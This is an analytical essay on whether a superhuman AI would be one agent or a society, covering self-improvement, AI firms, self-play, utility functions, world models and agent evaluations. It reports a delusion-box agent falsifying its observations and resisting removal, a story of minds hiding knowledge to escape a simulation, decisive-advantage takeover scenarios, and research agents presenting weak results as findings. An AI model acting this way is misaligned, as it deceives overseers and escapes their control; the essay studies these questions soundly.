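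A commenter on the post objected that some improvements do not lead to others. A program might learn to speed up all the loops in its own code, but then have nothing else to improve. Another replied that a program clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to find further improvements. The total gain depends on how much each improvement adds compared with the one before. If the first adds 10% of the program's original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20%. If each one adds at least as much as the one before, the total keeps growing until something else, such as hardware, limits it. In a later paper, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on reinvesting gains in ability to produce further gains.

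The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in 2017. This single design works for text, images and much else, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture. But because the researchers published it, rival companies could all build on it, and they added huge amounts of data, better chips and many smaller techniques, which fits Hanson's view better.

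If Hanson is entirely right, an AI needs access to pieces that many others have made. It still need not be a civilisation of many minds, because one AI could buy, copy or steal those pieces and act as a single agent.

### Companies whose workers share a goal

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued against keeping many independent firms, even if an AI can gain a lot from trade. Large companies have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers, but they stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai attributed much of this cost to people wanting different things. Managers have to monitor employees, departments fight over budgets, and people hide information that would weaken their position.

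Hidden information can prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Suppose a part costs £3 to make and three customers value it at £10, £7 and £4. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, £7 is the most profitable, with a profit of £4 from each of two customers. The third goes without, even though the part is worth £1 more to that customer than it costs to make. The seller can't fix this by asking customers what they would pay, since they would all give a low figure. If the seller and the customers were copies of one AI with a shared goal, they could tell the truth, and all three customers would get the part.

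A company of such copies would avoid most of these costs and could grow far larger than a human firm. Wei Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds, why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy. Bostrom had similarly noted in his book that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned this in the comments. In his experience of large companies, he had wanted the same things as the company but found its plan too big and complicated to understand. He thought copies with shared values might have the same trouble. Wei Dai replied that the company could run its divisions like separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination was especially valuable.

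Shah pointed out that these divisions would no longer compete with other firms, so the company would lose the information that comes from seeing which firms fail. He guessed that this loss would be small. Wei Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and the company could close any division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the rest. Shah agreed this was a good point, but he had imagined each division becoming the only supplier of its product, so the company could find that a division was inefficient and have nothing to replace it with.

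Shah's worry seems to be the best remaining argument for competition inside a very large AI, because accounts can show that a division is losing money without showing how a better one would work. The company could have two divisions do the same job and compare them. That would cost more, as competition does, but neither division would need its own goals. Wei Dai remained unsure about coordination. Hanson had told him that even people with identical values might coordinate badly for other reasons, but Wei Dai never found out which reasons Hanson meant.

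Several AIs with different goals might still exist at first. *Hutter on Singularity* quotes the AI theorist Marcus Hutter's expectation of "a society of cooperating and competing agents". This is a prediction about what will probably happen, and it could come true even if competition were unnecessary. Such a society might not last, either. In an email from 2008, *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they have to keep more employees in line. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals. If their utility functions were A and B, the new one might be

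$$U = wA + (1-w)B$$

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that they would have to negotiate. They would also need some way to check that the new AI really had this goal. Today's language models do not come with utility functions that anyone can read off and combine, so merging of this kind is speculative. The argument about copies in one company doesn't depend on it.

### Rivals in training

Competition might still be needed to produce a capable mind, even if the finished mind could work alone, as two game-playing systems from Google's DeepMind illustrate.

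AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After each game, it adjusted its parameters to predict the winner better and to choose the moves its search had favoured. At intervals, a newly trained version played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned in much the same way without the 400-game trials. Both systems needed an opponent, but one model could play both sides.

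The video game StarCraft II is less suited to plain self-play. Players can't see most of what their opponents are doing as they build their armies, and many strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that practises only against the latest version of itself can keep switching to whatever beats its last strategy and end up back where it started.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned to play StarCraft II first from recordings of human games and then by training in a league. Its main players had to do well against every opponent, while other players, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses in the main players. The final main players, one for each of the game's three species, ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder, which was still short of clearly beating the best humans. Each of them played its matches without help from the league.

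AlphaStar is evidence that competition works as a training method, but not that the resulting player must contain a society. The developers also designed the rivalry, using the exploiters to improve the main players.

A player that trains against itself can keep weaknesses that no opponent has exposed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. This outside rival had found a weakness that remained after millions of games of self-play. KataGo was still a single player that could beat any human who didn't know how to exploit that weakness.

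An AI can do without outside competition more easily in games than it could elsewhere. The rules of Go are exact, so a program can get almost unlimited practice by playing itself. The score is also exact, so nobody has to decide how much one outcome is worth compared with another. The program also starts with all the relevant facts, which Hayek said no economic planner could have. A company of AI copies could practise trading in a simulated economy, but the simulation would contain only the tastes and technologies somebody had put into it. To find out whether people want a new product, the company would have to offer it to them, and each failure would use up time and materials.

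## Whether goals must be scored against a detailed model of the world

The rules of Go provide an exact score, but an AI that wanted the world to contain more paperclips would have no such score. The last of the five premises is that an AI can pursue a dangerous goal like this only if it can score the goal against a detailed model of the world. If that is true, and if nobody can build such a model or connect a goal to it, the familiar stories about a single-minded machine could not come true, whether the machine contained one mind or many.

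### How a system scores its options

In the textbook account, an agent with a utility function chooses what to do in three steps. It predicts what might follow from each available action and how likely each outcome is. It gives every outcome a number. Then it takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, it looks for the action a that maximises

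$$\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s)$$

where P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s after action a, and U(s) is the number that the utility function gives to s.

Suppose a program runs a paperclip factory, and U is the number of clips the factory makes by evening. The old machine makes 1,000 clips on 90% of days and none on the rest, so U averages 900. A new machine makes 2,500 on half of days and none on the rest, so U averages 1,250 and the program chooses the new machine. If the goal were instead to fill an order for 500 clips, U would be 1 for success and 0 for failure. U would then average 0.9 with the old machine and 0.5 with the new one, so the program would choose the old one. The program predicts the same output from each machine in both cases, and only the value U gives to that output changes.

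The arithmetic is easy, but the program also has to identify paperclips from sensor data, such as a camera's grid of brightness values or a scale's reading in grams. It should count a clip that has rolled behind a crate, but not a photograph of a clip. The program therefore needs a model that represents paperclips, including those it can't currently see.

A program that only searches for good microchip settings avoids this problem. If its scoring formula ignores heat, the winning design may melt, but the program's goal doesn't cover what happens to a real chip. A program whose goal was for a better chip to exist would have to predict whether a factory could make the design and whether managers would approve it, and perhaps work out how to persuade them. The 2012 commenter doubted that anyone could manage this step.

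### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some quantity, based on the data they have. A tool then displays and explains the answer, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. Users who dislike the route can ask for another, and the program's scoring gives no credit for tricking them into accepting the first. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could run this way and that AGI probably could too.

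His example also counts against the strongest doubts about scoring. Google Maps is a tool, but it scores journeys on physical roads, using a model that contains little besides roads and traffic. So software can already score some real-world outcomes if the goal is narrow and people have built a suitable model.

Karnofsky holds that a tool can be turned into an agent by changing only its last instruction. Some people had told him that developers would make that change to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of safe goals either. He may be right, but that does not make developers any less likely to build agents.

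### Rewards from outside

Another way round the paperclip problem is to have the score arrive from outside. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, works like this. At each step it acts and receives an observation, part of which is a number called the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. To predict what will happen, it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far. It gives a program that is L bits long a weight of

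$$2^{-L}$$

so a program one bit longer counts half as much, and one ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Hutter proved that AIXI maximises the reward it can expect, but no computer could run it exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents the surrounding theory as a formal, general account of intelligence.

AIXI's world model is a weighted set of programs, and nothing in it has to represent a paperclip. An owner who wanted paperclips would have to make sure that the reward rose whenever a real one appeared. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider range of utility functions, which would let a user specify the goal. These functions still apply to the agent's history of actions and observations, so a user who wanted paperclips would have to describe them in those terms.

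An agent scored on its observations can gain by falsifying them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard discusses the "delusion box", an imaginary device by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 and the box always supplies the maximum, 1. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using it is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds five sixths, and an agent that explores will eventually become that confident if the box exists. In a 1954 experiment, rats did something similar when they neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

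A factory run by such an agent might report a perfect score while making no paperclips. The agent might still be dangerous, because if it expected people to take the box away, it would have a reason to stop them. To do that, it would need to predict their behaviour, but it would not need a way to count paperclips.

### Putting the goal into the model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the state of the model instead of from its observations. He compared this to how he judged his dogs' happiness when they were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves, not about any particular sight or sound of them.

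The agent can rarely be certain what state the world is in, so it averages over the possibilities. If h is its history of actions and observations, q is the most probable model and z is one way the hidden parts of the world might have developed, the utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

If the factory's program assigns a 70% chance to a sealed crate holding 1,000 clips and a 30% chance to it being empty, it counts the crate as 700 clips. Taping a photograph of clips over the camera doesn't raise the count, because the program's model includes the tape and predicts the same picture whether or not there are any clips.

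Hibbard used a tiny imaginary world to show that such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. The world has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them departs from it 1% of the time. An agent that replaced its observations with invented ones would soon lose track of the pattern. After 69 steps, there would be an even chance that it had missed at least one departure. Its guesses would get worse, lowering its expected score, so it chooses to keep observing the real variables.

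This explains how an agent could have goals about the world rather than about its sensors, but Hibbard gave only two small examples and no general proof. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from observing it. Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as a text description or some photographs, and letting it search the learned model for a match. If the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If it finds no match, it fails or continues learning.

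Hibbard assumed that someone would supply a matching algorithm. That was a large assumption in 2011, and the commenter's doubts about physical goals were most convincing on this point.

### When the model changes

Even a goal that fits an agent's model of the world might no longer fit if the agent replaces that model, a problem De Blanc (2011) described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. The agent then has to decide what its goal means before it can make plans.

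De Blanc suggested translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The agent can then score a new state s by averaging the old scores:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

Here φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. A program searches for the translation that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the agent will see.

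He tried this on an agent that believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovered there were five. The best translation his program found matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. The middle was less clear, because the new third position corresponded about equally to the old second and third. If the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new second position would have scored 1 and the new third about 0.5.

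De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The problem may be less serious for everyday goals than for his example about atoms. People still recognised paperclips after physicists changed their minds about what matter is made of, because people keep several levels of description at once. A machine could presumably do the same, although goals that depend on abstract ideas such as health or fairness would be harder to carry over.

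### How much a capable agent has to know

Scoring a goal against a model seems possible in principle, so the remaining question is how detailed the model must be. In one proposal that the commenter cited, an agent would have to simulate everything since the Big Bang to locate itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more useful standard in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They proved that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to.

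Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the true state, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

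The proof works by offering the agent choices that reveal what it has learned. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and an agent will pull it ten times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether to aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, "more than two" succeeds 62% of the time and "at most two" only 38%, while "at most three" succeeds 65% of the time. A good agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is two and "at most k" when k is three, and an observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

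Applied to every action in every state, this method recovers a whole model. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for an action that works half the time.

| Sub-goals in the longest goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
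| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that pursues longer goals needs a more accurate model, even if it usually fails at them. This does not apply to an agent that aims only at the next state. Its choices show which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Agents can also remain ignorant of rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world, and the model's average error fell as the goals got longer, roughly in line with the theorem.

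The result supports the premise in one way, because it means training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. But it also makes the premise much less reassuring. If broad capability comes with such a model, an AI good enough to outperform humanity at long, varied tasks would already have the model that a physical goal requires.

The theorem does not explain how to give such an agent the goal of making paperclips, because it assumes that the agent can receive a goal defined by the true states of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. He noted that an agent whose goals concern only its observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example,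 an agent that only has to make a camera show paperclips needs to know about cameras and photographs but not about wire.

### Models with only the useful parts

No real agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that one kind of simple agent can be good at everything only if it is perfect. If such an agent has any flaw, there is some long enough goal at which it does far worse than the best agent could. Small losses multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each step does less than 1% as well as possible after 500 steps.

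They therefore asked what an agent must know about one part of its environment if it does well on goals that depend on that part. For a 50% chance, goals with 11 sub-goals and δ = 0.1, their limit on the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.24 in the table. So an agent can know some things accurately and still have a completely wrong model of whatever its plans don't rely on. For instance, an agent that shops online has to understand the login page and the checkout form, but it can be wrong about much of the rest of the site.

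A partial model can even work better than a full one. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, tested simulated robot arms that moved objects on a table. A robot arm cannot pick up a block across the room, so a planner can ignore that action. Planners that considered only actions likely to succeed had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than planners with full models. But choosing what to leave out is risky. In one block-stacking test, a planner with a perfect simulator failed badly when it misjudged which actions were possible.

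DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero plans without a detailed model of the game. AlphaZero had the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) built in, so it could work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero no rules. MuZero turns the current position into a set of numbers, and a learned function updates them for each move it considers. It uses these numbers to predict only the immediate reward, the likely final result and which moves are worth trying next. The numbers need not describe the board or allow anyone to reconstruct it.

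MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best previous system at 42 of 57 Atari video games. Its model was good enough that searching for ten seconds a move improved its play at Go, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a drawback of such a minimal model. Across dozens of MuZero agents trained on three simple games, the model's predictions got worse as the behaviour it had to evaluate became less like the agent's own. MuZero works despite this because its search favours moves it already rates as promising, and its model predicts those best. Since the model stores only what matters for one score in one game, it would probably be of little use if the goal changed.

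A paperclip maximiser would fall between MuZero and the agents that Richens and colleagues describe. It has a single final goal, but to reach it on a large scale it would have to obtain metal, run factories and deal with people who objected. Each of these is a separate goal, so it would need a broad model of the world. That model would not need to be detailed, just as a steel company can make wire without tracking every atom. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

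### Goals stated in words

Agents built on language models take their goals in ordinary sentences. Suppose an office manager tells one to order more paperclips whenever the stock falls below 500. The agent's software sends the model this instruction and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a command, such as one to check the stock. The software runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is complete. In this basic design, no part of the system lists possible futures and scores each one.

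Scores do play a part in training, when developers often reward a model for outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly. These rewards shape the model's parameters, but the model doesn't look them up when it orders paperclips. An observer could still invent a utility function that fits the model's actions. As Karnofsky pointed out about Google Maps, one can do this for any set of actions, so it reveals nothing about how the system works.

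The word "paperclip" replaces much of the matching that Hibbard left to an algorithm. The model has learned from text how paperclips relate to wire, paper, shops and prices, so a short description is enough to identify them. The match is imprecise, and the agent may order plastic clips when the manager wanted wire ones. But people give one another goals in equally loose terms and still achieve a great deal.

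Some researchers doubt that these systems know enough about the world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models lack proper world models, although it allows that they may do well at many tasks without explicit ones. It presents its evidence, which comes from one simplified test environment, as an illustration. Khetarpal and colleagues also warn that a language model's false predictions can derail a planner. But they proved that an agent able to carry out a range of intentions stated in language must contain at least a partial world model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how reliable current systems are, which researchers can test by measuring how consistently the systems pursue their goals.

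Human beings are the clearest evidence that explicit scoring is unnecessary. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody could write human values as a utility function, because evolution built them from many separate mechanisms that respond to different situations. The paper draws the hopeful conclusion that AI does not value its own survival, because it lacks living things' drive to maintain themselves. Yet if the paper's account of human values is right, people have started wars and built nuclear weapons without a utility function. So the fifth premise is probably false if it requires an explicit score. A weaker version seems true, namely that an agent with large ambitions in the physical world needs fairly accurate knowledge of the parts that matter to its plans.

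### Who scores the goals of a society

The claim that a powerful AI must be a society also has a difficulty with goals. Such an AI would need a procedure for turning its members' views into collective decisions, and ordinary voting can produce contradictions.

Suppose three AI agents run a chip company. They all agree that the company should build a new factory if, and only if, its new design works (p) and customers will buy the chip (q). They vote on each statement:

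| | p: the design works | q: customers will buy it | p and q: build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can treat all members alike, treat all statements alike, allow members to hold any consistent set of views and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of views.

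Preferences can go wrong in a similar way. If A ranks three plans, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, Z, X and C ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. If each change of plan cost money, a company that always followed the majority could pay for three changes and end up with its original plan.

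Groups can avoid contradiction. The chip company could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows from them. It would then build the factory, although two of its three members oppose it. Pettit has argued that a group which reasons like this has a mind of its own, because its views are consistent over time and don't simply match what most of its members think.

Copies of one model with a shared goal could still face the dilemma, since p and q are questions of fact and the copies may have seen different evidence. They could share that evidence and perhaps come to agree. If they still disagreed, they could average their probabilities instead of counting votes. If A is certain of both statements, B is certain that only p is true and C is certain that only q is true, the averages are two thirds for p, two thirds for q and one third for both together, which are consistent. If the factory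 would gain £10 million when both are true and lose £2 million otherwise, its expected value is a third of £10 million minus two thirds of £2 million, which is £2 million, so the company should build it. If the loss would be £6 million, the expected value is negative and the company should not build it.

This works only if the members agree on what each outcome is worth. Members with different goals would have to negotiate a common set of numbers for the outcomes, much as Wei Dai imagined two AIs doing when they merge. The company would then predict the outcomes of each action, give each outcome its number and choose the action with the highest average, exactly as the paperclip program does.

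A defender of the civilisation claim can reply that societies do not have to be so orderly. Human companies regularly contradict themselves and still build chips. A society of AIs could probably tolerate some inconsistency too, but reversing decisions would waste time and resources in long projects such as building a factory. This would give it an incentive to settle more decisions by a common score, and the more it did so, the more it would behave like a single agent spread over many machines.

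## Whether a single model can be an effective agent

If a society of AIs would tend to behave like a single agent, developers might build that agent directly, which is roughly what the single-agent view expects. The case for this view is partly theoretical, based on what one very capable system could do, and partly empirical, based on how well single models already work alone and how steadily they pursue a goal.

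### How one system could stay ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how one system could end up in control. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. In past races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI took a decade to get from human level to far beyond it, several projects would probably be at similar levels throughout. If the transition took a week, the leader would finish about three weeks before a project one month behind had started the transition. The leader could then use its AI to stop the others. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top.

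This argument is about speed, and it leaves open whether the winner would be one mind or many. A world government would also be a singleton, and the leading project might run thousands of copies of its model. The argument also requires that rivals not quickly acquire the leader's advances. If those advances spread as quickly as the transformer did, the outcome would be closer to what Hanson expects.

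In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why a single system might become a determined agent. They describe intelligence as two abilities, predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. Developers reward models for succeeding at hard tasks, and persistence helps with nearly all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect training to produce systems that behave as if they want things, although nobody has chosen what they want. If this is right, more capable models should be more consistent in what they pursue, which researchers can test.

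Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a strong version of the single-agent view in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does, thinks the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that language models lack. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design or learn to pilot a robot without changes to that design. He argues that copies of one AI design could do the same. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a system with human ability and speed. Once the method produced anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of research, whereas the forecast *AI 2027* envisions millions.

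Byrnes bases the hardware figure on his view of which computations the brain performs, and nobody has yet found the method he describes. He considers an objection in the style of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that progress would be gradual because developers could use extra speed, size and copying early on to make up for a system's weaknesses. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. His failure to identify a bottleneck is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially for a method that doesn't exist yet.

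His evidence from the brain also points in two directions. He writes that humans invented farming, science and computers with one brain design, but they did so in large groups over many generations. He mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to learn from. Each child's brain had the ability, but they needed one another to turn it into a language, and did so after new schools had brought them together.

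Byrnes pictures superintelligence as an army of a million fast, telepathic clones of the mathematician John von Neumann. So he is defending a single design, which he assumes will run as many copies. This fits the single-agent view, provided the clones share a goal.

### A civilisation that stands for one mind

Yudkowsky used a similar picture in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with commentary. In the story, people are much cleverer on average than they are now, and potential Einsteins are common. Some of the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, which turns out to be a message. The next part takes ten years to arrive, and humanity spends the decades between parts analysing them. People work out the physics of the world outside, and that their own world is a simulation run by beings who think extremely slowly. They hide how much they know and eventually persuade someone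 outside to mix chemicals that give them a foothold there, by which point very little time has passed for those beings.

The story is meant to show how much a fast, clever mind could infer from very little data. In the commentary, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. If so, a shortage of data would limit an AI much less than *Limits to Learning* and Kelly suggest. But the story can't establish this, because its author decides which inferences succeed. If a few frames fit both Newton's theory and Einstein's, more thinking won't reveal which is true.

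Yudkowsky's story is about one superior mind but, oddly, casts a whole civilisation in the leading role. The choice is understandable, because readers can't imagine the thoughts of someone far cleverer than themselves, but they can imagine many clever people with plenty of time. On this reading, the civilisation stands for an amount of thinking that one mind could also do. A supporter of the civilisation claim could answer that the story would be much less believable with one immortal scientist in place of humanity, because she would have nobody to notice her mistakes or pursue the theories she had dismissed.

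The story therefore supports the claim that fast thinking is powerful more than the claim that one mind is enough. But its civilisation is unlike any real one. Billions of people keep a secret for generations and carry out one plan, and nobody sells the secret or warns the beings outside. They are many minds with one goal, like the thousand copies that design a microchip, and the beings outside would have no reason to treat them as more than one opponent.

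### How long a task one model can finish

Real models are easier to assess. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

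In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026, METR also made a correction that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%.

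A 50% chance of success is far from reliable. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. Its chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is then

$$0.5^{\,t/16}$$

It would finish 99% of tasks that take a person about 14 minutes, about 80% of those that take five hours, 18% of those that take forty hours, and practically none that take a year. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR's curve has a different shape. An agent that could notice and repair its own mistakes would do much better on long tasks.

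Time horizons are relevant to the weakest standard for outperforming humanity, which is outperforming any individual. Two days of one person's work is a lot for a program to do unaided, but companies and research fields take on projects that nobody could finish alone.

Some recent results look more like the work of a team. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Its list does not separate lone agents from groups, and at least one item, a search for new uses for existing drugs, involved several agents. A computer can also check many of these results. The translated program either passes its tests or fails them, and many of the manuscripts contain proofs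 in a form that software can verify.

### Research without an answer key

Most research has no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions that have no automatic score. The questions were the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what it produced.

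The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small data sets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also spent less than half of their money and stopped hours before their time ran out, although their papers did not meet even their own standard.

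The agents had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They had a second opinion, which is one of the things a society is supposed to provide, but lacked a good way to use it, or perhaps someone with the power to stop a failing project. A funding body does this for human researchers, but a single agent could also follow a rule to start again after a certain number of bad reviews.

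Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but call both papers unambiguously poor. They repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, so the study compared the agents with a good research team, not an average person. The agents fell well short of that standard on open-ended research, but the study didn't test whether an AI could outperform humanity as a whole. The findings may also soon stop applying to newer models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on several of them.

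### Whether a model's preferences are consistent

An agent that worked alone for months would need to keep roughly the same goals throughout. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, to get a probability instead of a single answer.

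They then looked for one set of numbers that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome has an average utility m and a spread s, which allows for some randomness. To predict how a model will choose between outcomes 1 and 2, they divided the gap between the averages by a combined spread:

$$d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

The standard bell curve then turns d into the probability that the model prefers outcome 1. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, it is 76%. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, a utility function describes the model's stated preferences.

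Larger models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a contradiction that can arise when a group votes on its plans. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

This is what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly recorded models' stated preferences, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently in a questionnaire may do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the results go beyond repeating scattered opinions from the training data. That seems right, though a model that has learned to play one consistent character would pass the same test.

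### Whether a model fails in a consistent way

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour instead, and in particular at mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. An agent with no stable goal should fail in a different way each time. To separate the two, they used a standard formula:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

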